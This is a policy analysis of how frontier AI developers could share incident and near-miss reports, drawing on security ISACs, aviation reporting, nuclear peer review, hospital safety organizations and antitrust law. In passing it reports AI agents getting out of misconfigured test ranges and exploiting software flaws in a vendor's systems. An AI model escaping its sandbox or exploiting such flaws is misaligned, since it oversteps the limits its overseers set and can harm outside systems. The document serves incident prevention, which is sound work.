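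The centers' own figures mostly measure activity. RH-ISAC, the retail and hospitality center, reports in its *Year in Review 2025* that 96% of members were engaged and that members shared nearly 20,000 items. It also reports that 59% actively shared intelligence, which is more than one might expect from a voluntary group. These figures don't measure whether members suffered fewer breaches or caught them sooner, and none of the government reviews compares members with similar non-members.

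### The rise and fall of Automated Indicator Sharing

The best numbers come from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a government program that works alongside the ISACs. CISA launched the free service in 2016 under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. When a participant detects an attack, it can submit an indicator, such as the address of a malicious server or the signature of a malicious file. CISA then distributes the indicator in a form that other participants' software can use to block the same attacker.

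The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published these figures in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The totals include a small share of "defensive measures", which are techniques for detecting or stopping an attack.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
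| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation in the program and the volume of information shared both peaked in 2020, with volume reaching twelve million items. But DHS OIG (2022) audited 2019 and 2020 and found that CISA had made limited progress on the quality of the information. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the auditors' finding that quality was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats".

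Participation halved in 2021, from 304 organizations to 150, while volume fell by only 18%. In 2022 volume fell by over 90%, mainly because one federal agency that had supplied about nine million items stopped sharing. The Record reports that the agency had unspecified security concerns. Its departure can't explain the loss of participants the year before. In a 2024 audit, the inspector general blamed that loss partly on CISA's lack of any strategy for recruiting and keeping participants, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. Poor quality may also have driven participants away, but the audits don't establish that.

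The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided. One cybersecurity company joined in March and supplied 89% of one of the program's main collections and 83% of another. The company added more than eight million items in all, while all other participants combined supplied fewer than 2.3 million. The program cost about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $9,500 for each of its 105 participants.

The inspector general also asked 135 participants what they thought of AIS. Only ten replied, all of them private companies, and they said it was useful. Participants who found it useless would have had little reason to reply, so the ten companies' approval is weak evidence.

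A single developer could make an AI sharing scheme look just as busy by automatically uploading thousands of jailbreaks. The number of members that sent something another member used would be a more informative measure and much harder to inflate.

### A strong center and two fragile ones

FS-ISAC is the usual example of a successful center. In 2004 it had 200 members, which by its own estimate held 90% of the financial sector's assets, and it paid staff to analyze what they submitted. FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* reports a community of more than 5,000 firms in 75 countries. Firms probably would not have kept paying for 25 years if they got nothing in return. But growth is an imperfect measure of value, because US bank regulators recommended in 2014 that financial institutions take part, and some firms may have joined mainly to please their examiners.

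The food industry's center opened in February 2002 with more than 40 trade associations behind it, but in 2004 it had no funding and depended on volunteers from those associations. Its members' privacy concerns prevented it from doing its own analysis, so it relied on the Department of Homeland Security. The center disbanded in 2008. Money alone would not have fixed its problems, because members had withheld the information that analysts needed to produce something worth joining for.

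The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, shows that a center can be vulnerable even when its members want it. New York State paid for it at first, but it came to depend on federal money. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million from its support for this center and a sister center for elections, and at the end of September ended the funding agreement. The Multi-State ISAC then began charging for membership. This was hardest on small towns and counties, which have few security staff and the least money for outside help.

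In 2001, GAO described a smaller case of the same weakness, in which one group had to abandon a secure website after its sponsor withdrew. AIS had a similar weakness in its supply of information. A center for AI developers should therefore know in advance what it would lose if its largest funder or contributor left, particularly since one company could be both.

### Attackers, flaws and mistakes

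Information about an attacker is the easiest kind to share. A bank that sends out the address of a malicious server reveals little about itself, and the recipients' software can block the address before anyone reads a report. Almost all the sharing counted in the AIS figures is of this kind.

Companies also use the centers to warn each other about flaws in products and suppliers they share. In December 2021, for example, members of CISA's industry partnership collected and passed on signs that attackers were exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used software library. FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* describes rapid response calls and advisories after incidents at major suppliers to the financial sector. OpenAI and Meta were in a similar position in July 2026, when both needed to hear about a fault at Irregular. However, the sources don't measure how much faster members fixed the problems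 as a result of the centers' work.

Accounts of companies' own mistakes are much rarer in this evidence. FS-ISAC's *End User License Agreement* allows members to share incidents, vulnerabilities and solutions, so a bank could report that it had left its own network open. This scope is wider than the Frontier Model Forum's. Neither the agreement nor the reviews show how often banks make such reports.

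GAO's 2001 study provides the closest evidence. Members of the groups it examined shared lessons learned and pointed out weaknesses in one another's planned systems. They did so in closed meetings, usually with the same people each time. Several groups removed victims' names from their documents or kept no written record of discussions about specific incidents. So competitors can be frank about their weaknesses under such conditions. But a weakness in a planned system is easier to discuss than one that has already let a model attack a third party's database.

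Banks that share information about attacks have a common enemy. When one bank exposes a criminal's methods, every bank benefits and the criminal loses. When an AI developer reports that its own model broke out of a badly configured test, there is no criminal to blame. Customers and regulators may hold the failure against the developer, and a rival could mention it in a sales pitch. Banks' willingness to share attackers' addresses is therefore poor evidence that AI developers will share their own mistakes.

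The contrast is not absolute, since a break-in often succeeds because the victim neglected something, and reporting it can expose that neglect. Centers have reduced this problem by letting a bank send the attacker's address without explaining how the attacker got in. An AI developer could similarly send rivals a way to test their own networks without describing what its model did. The report would then be more like a warning about a flaw than an admission. But engineers get many suggestions for extra checks and may ignore one that comes without evidence that the fault is real. Adding "we found this fault in our own systems" would help, and it reveals less than a full account.

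Lessons from mistakes also stay useful longer than attackers' addresses. An attacker can switch to a new server in minutes, so a warning that arrives after five months, like the FBI's, may be worthless. The open network in Irregular's environments had let a model out by January 2026 and was still causing problems in July. If someone had spotted the January incident and taken five months to warn the other customers, the warning would have arrived around June, when it could still have helped. The poor record of fast, automated sharing is therefore less discouraging for AI developers than it first appears, because what they need to share stays useful despite some delay.

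### What the better centers had in common

Trust is the factor that members mention most, and the centers that had it built it deliberately. Many of the groups GAO studied in 2001 encouraged companies to send the same person to every meeting, and some refused to admit substitutes. People in information technology changed jobs often, so groups had to decide whether someone who left for another company could stay in the group. Most allowed it, but two did not if the new employer was outside the group. A forum of AI developers would also need such a rule, because someone who moves to a rival still has the other members' trust and knows what they have shared in confidence.

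Good analysts gave members a reason to keep participating. Several participants told GAO that sharing for its own sake had no value, because security staff needed analysis that offered solutions. In one group, a member could send a question to the group's experts, who clarified it and passed it to everyone else. The experts worked on the problem while members commented, then sent out a final analysis with possible solutions. This arrangement would suit a developer that suspects a benchmark task is impossible. An analyst could collect other developers' results on the same task and settle the question in a day or two.

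Analysis takes time, however, and participants acknowledged that it can delay a warning, which is another reason to send the basic check first.

A center needs enough members to cover its sector, but people are more candid in a small group. In a concentrated sector, a few members can provide most of the coverage. In 2004 the public transit center included less than 5% of transit agencies, yet those agencies carried 60 to 70% of passengers. The information technology center claimed to cover 90% of desktop operating systems and 85% of routers. AI development is similarly concentrated, with a handful of companies building most of the leading models. However, members would have less anonymity in the Frontier Model Forum, with its six members, than a bank has among 5,000 firms.

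The six still need a way to reach vendors and smaller developers. The center for university networks offers one model. In 2004 it published only aggregate information and gave sensitive details only to the affected institutions. The Forum could similarly discuss a fault among its members and then contact only the outside companies that might have the same fault.

Prompt feedback is harder to judge because the reviews contain more evidence of its absence than of its presence. Health officials told GAO in 2023 that CISA and the FBI could take weeks to alert them to an incident in their own sector. Staff at one ISAC complained that AIS did not tailor its information to particular sectors, so companies did not always know what to do with it. By contrast, FS-ISAC could convene a crisis call in an hour, although a quick call doesn't guarantee that someone will fix the problem.

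A forum of AI developers could measure this directly with a low-cost version of the financial center's exercises. It could send every member a practice warning, clearly labeled as a drill, with instructions for an engineer to test one network and reply with the result. If the warning goes out on a Friday afternoon and two of the six companies have not replied by Monday, the forum has found a fault in its channel before it has to send a real warning.

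## What anonymized near-miss reporting has achieved elsewhere

Security centers mostly share information about attackers. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have schemes for more awkward reports, in which people describe their own mistakes, ideally before anyone is hurt. These schemes have led to many specific repairs, but there is much less evidence that they prevent accidents. Most also rely on a large pool of possible senders to keep each one anonymous, which is hard to do when only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models.

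### Pilots report to NASA instead of their regulator

In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport. The pilots told their company, but there was no way to pass the lesson to other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board (NASA, 2021).

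The FAA, which regulates US aviation, opened a reporting program in 1975. It received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said the system would not work if reports went to the FAA, and proposed sending them to NASA instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976, run by NASA and partly funded by the FAA.

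NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the procedure. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant files a report online or by mail. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days and combine it with any other reports of the same event. If they see a hazard that someone could fix, they send a de-identified alert to the organization responsible. They may also phone the reporter with questions. Afterward they return the part of the form with the reporter's name and address, and destroy the original. The report is confidential while NASA works on it and becomes anonymous only later, which gives analysts time to find out what happened.

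The returned slip is the reporter's proof of filing, and it can be worth a lot. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

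NASA forwards accident reports to accident investigators and crime reports to the FAA and the Justice Department, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Under similar terms at OpenAI, the incident with the blocked spreadsheet agent would qualify for leniency, but the Hugging Face breach would not.

By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, one for every 278 reports. Most of the documented repairs are small. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a usable route. Another alert led the FAA to correct a discrepancy between two charts. ASRS can't order such changes, so it relies on the recipients of its alerts to make them.

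The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, but nobody thinks flying became 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many flights. The immunity also affects who files, since a pilot who may have broken a rule has more to gain than one who merely noticed a hazard. Counts from the public database are further biased because fewer than 20% of reports get into it.

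### Airlines pool their flight data

Airlines are direct competitors, which makes the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), launched by the FAA and the industry in 2007, the closest parallel to an exchange among AI developers. ASIAS combines employees' safety reports with data that aircraft record automatically, so it can pick up events that no pilot thought to report.

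Participating airlines send their data to MITRE, the nonprofit that also runs an AI incident-sharing program. MITRE removes details such as the aircraft's tail number and can combine the rest with radar data and controllers' reports. A board of FAA and industry representatives decides which studies to run. The results go to joint safety teams, which recommend changes and track whether they work. An airline can also compare its operations with a de-identified average of everyone's. The rules allow only the study of systemic safety problems and forbid using the data to punish anyone.

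Participants would not share sensitive data until these protections existed, and ASIAS began with only a few airlines. FAA (2020) reported 45 commercial carriers, more than 31 million flight records and 500,000 safety reports. A later audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) counted 41 airlines, which the FAA estimated accounted for 99% of air carrier operations. Competitors will evidently pool detailed records of their operations if they trust the organization that holds them.

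An industry-government safety team has adopted safety measures that United's safety chief called the team's first "without a previous fatal accident". Acting before a crash is a change in how the industry works, but it isn't evidence of how many crashes the measures prevented.

Confidentiality restricted who could use the data. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the FAA did not let its own inspectors look at the data and was still years from using it to predict problems. DOT OIG's later audit found that the FAA had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis.

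### A collision with the warnings on file

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The investigation provides the best available evidence of what reporting schemes miss. Homendy (2026) presented the investigators' full analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

A review of pilots' reports in ASIAS from February 2020 to October 2024 found 85 that described close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, or about 18 a year. Surveillance data showed helicopters and airplanes passing within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month, or roughly 260 times for every report. Many of those encounters were routine at that airport, so the ratio overstates how much pilots underreported. On a stricter measure, helicopters on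 two routes came within 500 feet of an airplane 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. The number of reports is still only about a quarter of that, though the two counts don't cover exactly the same events.

The bigger failure was that nobody acted. ASIAS had some of the surveillance data but didn't actively monitor it. The airline that operated the jet belonged to ASIAS but had no access to that data, and the Army did not take part. The FAA's air traffic organization had access to nearly everything. An automated system gave it 874 preliminary reports of risky operations in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and its reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. After a near collision in 2013, a working group of local controllers had unsuccessfully proposed moving or eliminating the helicopter route.

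Even after the crash, the air traffic organization declined the accident investigators' request for more detail from a federal safety database, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*.

De-identification can worsen this kind of problem by hiding the information from the one party that could fix it. Helicopter operators near the airport were largely unaware that their aircraft had been triggering collision warnings in airliners' cockpits. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. The investigators recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such events and publish a database using a single definition of "too close". *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) adds that the Army's own reporting system contained no near-miss reports from the area, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the route was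 safe.

An AI scheme could fail in the same way. If a host received a de-identified report about a test range and only added it to a quarterly trend, the vendor might never learn that its network was open. The host needs permission to contact whoever can close the network, and someone at the organization it contacts has to be responsible for replying.

### Nuclear operators grade one another by name

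The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) takes almost the opposite approach to anonymity. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and the industry founded INPO two months later.

The fullest description of INPO comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied it as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent staff, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and a third were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site.

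INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Each year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain it on the spot, and a 5 leads to a shutdown. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO names only the sites that earned a 1.

Utilities also face financial pressure, because their mutual insurer can see the grades and charges top-rated sites less. The insurer requires policyholders to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and no utility has ever left INPO.

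The best-documented result comes from Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The utility's response did not satisfy INPO, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually ordered a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the utility's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO, in its first 15 years, also persuaded some companies to close plants, or delay opening them, until they had fixed particular problems.

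INPO shares lessons as well as grades. It reviews events at individual plants and alerts all members to those that could happen elsewhere. It removes the site's name from inspection lessons before posting them on its private portal. Its alerts can reach members before the regulator issues a notice. In February 1990, NRC staff were drafting a public notice about faulty relief valves when INPO warned its members about the same problem, and the NRC then dropped its notice. This happened about 12 times in two years, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

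GAO objected that the public never saw those warnings and recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway. INPO argued that distributing its evaluations more widely would make plants defensive and less candid. Both concerns are legitimate, but they conflict less than they seem to, because a notice about a valve need not include a frank evaluation of the plant that found the fault. Utilities also had to report significant events to the NRC, which made those reports public, so INPO's confidential information supplemented a mandatory public record. AI developers have much less of a public record for a private exchange to supplement.

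US nuclear reactors became much more reliable after the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in response to the Three Mile Island accident. A year after the accident, reactors ran about 60% of the time, and by 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years, according to Claims Journal (2010). INPO may not explain all of the improvement, because the commission that called for self-policing also called for strict federal standards, and operators gained another 30 years of experience running their plants. A 1998 MIT study that modeled INPO's effects credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That is better evidence than the trend alone, although it still relies on an estimate of what would have happened without INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and questions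 whether an organization can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

Newer companies are also less eager to join. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors was in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. Most of the newcomers have never built a reactor, and an industry consultant said that those who haven't seen INPO's benefits tend to regard it as red tape. Startups could be similarly reluctant to join an AI exchange built by the six largest developers.

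### Hospitals have legal privilege and still hold back

A 2005 law set up a US system for learning from medical errors. Hospitals may send reports and analyses to a patient safety organization, a private or public body that studies them and suggests improvements. The law makes this material confidential and largely shields it from subpoenas, but these protections don't cover the patient's original medical record. The organizations may pass data to a national network of databases after a contractor removes anything that would identify a patient or hospital.

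The local part of the scheme seems to work reasonably well. By 2019, more than half of acute care hospitals worked with such an organization, and nearly all of them found it valuable. Studies of specific interventions also found safety improvements at member hospitals.

National data sharing has gone badly. Between 2010 and 2022, only 3 to 13 organizations a year submitted data to the national network, although 108 were on the federal list in 2023. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), concluded that the program "has fallen short" of producing learning on a national scale.

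In 2019, HHS OIG found that 31 of 74 organizations couldn't contribute because they did not use the government's standard definitions. Doubts about the legal protection also made some hospitals reluctant to share, two decades after Congress had passed the law. Hospitals often had to describe the same event differently for different recipients. For example, they reported patients' falls to Medicare, which used the data to adjust payments, but those data didn't help a safety organization work out how to prevent falls. AI developers could face a similar problem if regulators, customers and peers each want their own form.

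Independent reviews have measured patient harm, while the other schemes mostly lack such a measure. The reviews found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered some harm in 2008 and 25% in 2018. This is little improvement, though harm might have increased without the program. The inspector general also found that hospitals' own reporting systems had missed about half of the harm, so a safety organization would not learn of that half even if it received every report its hospitals had.

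### Hiding one company among six

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, so a pilot who files one is among many, but the Frontier Model Forum has six members. Suppose the Forum circulates a de-identified warning that a member's supposedly offline test range had internet access. The table shows how likely a reader is to guess which member reported it, if every member that fits the description is equally likely.

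| What the warning reveals | Someone outside the Forum | Another member that uses the vendor | A member that doesn't use the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member found an open test range | 1 in 6 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| The vendor's name, if four members use it | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 4 |
| Also a model about to launch, which fits two of the four | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2, or certain if the reader is the other one | 1 in 2 |

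Members can guess who sent a warning better than outsiders can because each member can rule itself out. After the third row, a test date or an unusual tool could reveal the sender to everyone. If each detail rules out half of the remaining candidates, two or three are enough to identify one company among six, while identifying one member of a 5,000-member center takes about twelve.

Assuming that all customers are equally likely to be the sender also overstates the sender's anonymity. If one customer runs half of the vendor's tests, readers who know this will see a 50% chance that it is the sender once they read the vendor's name. The vendor can probably identify the sender from its own logs. Leaving out the vendor's name would help, but recipients need it to know whether the warning concerns them.

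**Delay** hides a warning's connection to recent events. A delay of even a few days would have made a warning useless to AISI in July 2026, but a month's delay would have mattered less for the long-lived fault at Irregular. A host could send the technical check immediately and the account of what happened later.

**Batching** means releasing several unrelated reports together, perhaps every quarter, so that readers can't match each one to a particular week. This works only if there are enough reports. Six members might submit only one in some quarters, and there would be no others to release with it.

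**Merging** combines reports of the same fault, as ASRS does. If two of the vendor's four customers report the fault, the chance that any given customer was a sender is 1 in 2, up from 1 in 4 with a single report. But readers can't tell which of the two had the more embarrassing incident. In a small group, merging therefore hides which details belong to which company better than it hides which companies had the fault.

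A neutral investigator would receive the full report under the sender's name, ask questions and write the warning in its own words, as NASA's analysts do. It could also ask every member to run a check before revealing that anyone had found a problem, so that the sender's result would arrive with the others. This is the most useful way to keep some anonymity, but it requires staff who understand test environments and creates another place from which secrets can leak.

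Instead of reporting anonymously, companies could share reports under their own names and keep them confidential within the group, as the nuclear operators did with their grades. Recipients could then call the engineer who found the fault and ask how the network was set up. This is probably the better default for six companies, because a promise of anonymity is likely to fail in such a small group, and a company that readers have identified once may not report again. The Forum could still remove names from anything it sends to vendors or smaller developers, as INPO does when it posts lessons.

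But INPO had advantages that an AI group would lack. Utilities mostly served separate territories when they founded it, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. AI companies also have no shared insurer that could make leaving the group expensive. The oil spill commission expected fears about antitrust law and proprietary information to make an INPO for drilling harder to create, and both fears apply to AI.

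### What the AI proposals borrow

The current proposals for AI use parts of these schemes. MITRE's anonymized AI program resembles ASIAS on a small scale. The reusable tests in the SAFE draft would go further than ASRS's alerts, which leave recipients to work out what to do. CSET's proposed mix of mandatory and voluntary reports is closest to the reporting system around INPO.

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum cites aviation and nuclear energy as industries to learn from. It recommends deciding in advance who needs which information, because a vague mandate can leave members with too many trivial reports while warnings fail to reach the people who need them. The Reagan National collision supports this advice. The Forum also warns that early deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the root cause. ASRS handles this well, since a pilot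 has to file within ten days but doesn't have to explain why the event happened.

The record gives less support to the Forum's view that near misses should be reported mainly through voluntary channels. Voluntary reporting has worked at ASRS, where a prompt report can protect a pilot from a penalty. Hospitals had confidentiality but no comparable reward, and their national database collected little data. The published terms of the Forum's agreement don't mention a reward for reporting a near miss. A government could offer leniency, but this would be an incentive only if the company would otherwise face a penalty, and even the Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold. Mandatory reporting alone wouldn't solve the problem either. Controllers at Reagan National had a mandatory reporting system as well as voluntary ones, and the FAA still missed the pattern.

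Experience in other industries supports Public Citizen's objection to relying on voluntary AI initiatives. The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it. It cited a voluntary program, started in 2004, that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended the program during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed". INPO, by contrast, meets with the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. A proposal that copies INPO's private meetings without involving a regulator omits much of what made those meetings effective.

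The commission also thought the oil industry's main trade association should not run a safety body, because it had a long record of lobbying against stricter rules. Companies choosing a host for AI near-miss reports should apply the same test.

### Engineers, companies or logs

ASRS takes reports from individuals, and there is a good case for letting AI engineers report too, because they often see a fault before anyone with authority to disclose it does. The late-May observations at OpenAI might have gone further through a confidential channel to an outside host than they did through the company's own channels.

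But an AI engineer would risk more by reporting than a pilot does. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's certificate, whereas an engineer's main risk is being fired or sued by an employer, and a reporting scheme can't promise that won't happen. The engineer would also be easier to identify, since perhaps a dozen people know about a particular test. The engineer may also lack the network logs that would show how the agents got out.

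Companies can supply the logs, fix the fault and authorize disclosure, but they can also decide that a report is too embarrassing to send. Airlines have a workable compromise. Employees file reports through an airline safety program, and those reports also go to ASRS or ASIAS. An AI developer could collect engineers' reports internally and forward the technical facts to a neutral host within a few days. Engineers would keep the right to contact the host directly if the company did not act. The host could then ask the company about the fault without saying who reported it.

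Neither group can report what it hasn't noticed, as the January incident in Irregular's environment showed. AI developers could copy the part of ASIAS that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or attention. Their systems can log every network connection an agent makes, much as an aircraft records its flight. Each company could run the same search over its logs and tell the host how many test runs it searched and how many had an unexpected outside connection. Unlike a count of reports, these numbers give a rate, which each company could compare with the average.

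In a group of six companies, even an average can reveal confidential information. Suppose the companies search equal numbers of runs and the average is 5 affected runs per 100,000. A company that found none can work out that the other five average 6, but not which of them is worst. If one member then leaves and the average for the remaining five is 3, readers can calculate that the departed company's rate was 15. The host should therefore avoid publishing comparable figures just before and just after a member leaves.

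## What antitrust law allows

Banks, airlines and nuclear operators pool safety information under the same US antitrust law that applies to AI developers. US and EU law almost certainly allow a developer to tell a rival that a test network was open and how to check for the same fault. The legal risk is that the companies might also discuss competitive matters, such as release dates, or agree to act together, such as by dropping a vendor.

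### How US courts treat shared information

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". It does not apply to a company acting alone, so a developer can publish an account of its own failure, or halt its own tests, without violating it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the two tests that courts apply to agreements. Courts treat price fixing and the division of markets as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend such an agreement by pointing to its benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

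Competitors can break the law merely by exchanging information. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest prices they had charged or quoted particular customers. Although they had not agreed to follow those prices, the Supreme Court found the exchange illegal because a few large sellers of a nearly identical product could use it to keep prices steady.

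In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court explained that exchanging information, even about prices, is not illegal per se, because it sometimes makes a market more competitive. Judges must consider the industry's structure and the nature of the information. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court used this approach to revive a lawsuit against 14 oil companies that had allegedly shared detailed salary data. The court considered an exchange more suspicious if the data were current, specific and secret, and if the companies met to discuss them.

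A warning about an open test range is also current, specific and secret, and a few companies dominate the market for leading AI models. These features matter because they make it easier for rivals to stop competing, but an engineer who hears that Irregular's range was open learns nothing about what Anthropic will charge for its next model. A plaintiff would struggle to show any harm to competition, and the developer could point to safer tests as a benefit. None of the three cases involved safety faults, so a lawyer has to reason by analogy, though the analogy isn't difficult.

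Recent enforcement has also focused on prices. The Justice Department sued in August 2024 over an alleged exchange of rental data that landlords used to set rents, and Mondaq reports that the department settled with one participant a year later.

### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice is informal coordination that falls short of an agreement. If an exchange restricts competition "by object", the European Commission doesn't have to prove that it affected the market. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply this stricter treatment to exchanges about intended prices, future output and features of future products that matter to customers. An unreleased model's test scores could easily fall into the last group, but a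 network setting would not.

EU courts are also strict with companies that only listen. They presume that a company that hears a rival's plans and stays in the market will take those plans into account, unless it publicly distances itself or reports the exchange to the authorities. One meeting can be enough for this presumption to apply. An engineer who hears a release date on a safety call should therefore object at once and leave if the discussion continues.

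The most useful warning for engineers is a 2021 case in which the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over regular technical meetings with Daimler, which avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The three companies had agreed on the size of the tanks that hold a fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust. In the Commission's view, they had agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. AI developers would run a similar risk if they agreed not to use stronger sandboxes than one another. They can share a minimum standard as long as each company remains free to exceed it.

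Article 101 also exempts some agreements that do restrict competition. The companies must show that the agreement brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. A plain warning about a network fault should not need the exemption.

### Guidance that came and went

US agencies have previously approved something very close to failure sharing. In 2000 the Justice Department reviewed a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, for energy companies to exchange information about physical and computer security. The department had no objection as long as the companies limited the exchange to security and did not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation.

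In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, extended that reasoning to cybersecurity. They had heard that lawyers were advising companies not to share threat information with competitors. They answered that antitrust law was not, and should not be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing of it, as Schnabel and Crane recount in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The agencies reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same is true of information about a test-range fault.

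The agencies have since withdrawn two other sets of guidance. One was their statements on health care, which from the 1990s had included "safety zones", conditions under which the agencies would not normally challenge an exchange of price or wage data. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each figure had to combine data from at least five providers, none of which could account for more than a quarter of it. Lawyers in other industries used these conditions as a rule of thumb until the Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. A forum that publishes average failure rates for six AI developers could still adopt the five-company minimum as a precaution, though this would do more to protect the companies' secrets than to prevent an antitrust violation.

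In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. The FTC's majority considered them outdated, but Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. Schnabel and Crane think the withdrawal increased uncertainty, and it probably did, because the guidelines explained how the agencies would analyze a collaboration. But the guidelines' main safety zone covered only groups with no more than 20% of a market, and the leading AI developers together would have far exceeded that limit.

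In early 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines. Several groups, including the research organization RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, asked them to address AI security. According to Just Security, the agencies had issued nothing on the subject by that summer, and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

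Agency guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or states, so Congress followed the 2014 statement with a law. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" or help one another with a threat. The act also protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. It does not protect price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans.

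The definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities, and a feature of either software or a procedure can count as a vulnerability if it could help someone defeat a security control. The flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in Artifactory clearly qualify. Irregular's open range is a harder case because its models had no barrier to defeat, but a lawyer could still argue that exchanging a fix helps prevent attacks on outsiders' systems. A task that no agent can solve has nothing to do with cybersecurity, so the act doesn't cover it.

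The protection has also been unreliable. The act lapsed at the end of September 2025, when its original term expired, and Congress revived it that November with only a short extension. In mid-2026 Roll Call reported that long-term renewal was still stalled, partly because of political objections to the cybersecurity agency CISA. A draft AI bill would extend the act through fiscal 2035. Until Congress passes a long renewal, a company relying on the act should check that it is in force on the day of the exchange.

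### What is safe to share

The risk depends mostly on whether the information would help a rival predict or influence competition.

| Information | Antitrust risk | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| An open test network, the check and the fix | Very low | Send it promptly |
| An impossible benchmark task or a faulty grader | Very low | Tell the benchmark's maintainers and other users |
| A fault at a named vendor | Low for the facts, high for a joint refusal to buy | Share the facts and let each company decide alone what to do |
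| What each company pays the vendor | High | Leave it out |
| An unreleased model's scores | Moderate, and higher if they reveal when the model will launch | Describe the fault without the scores, or use a released model |
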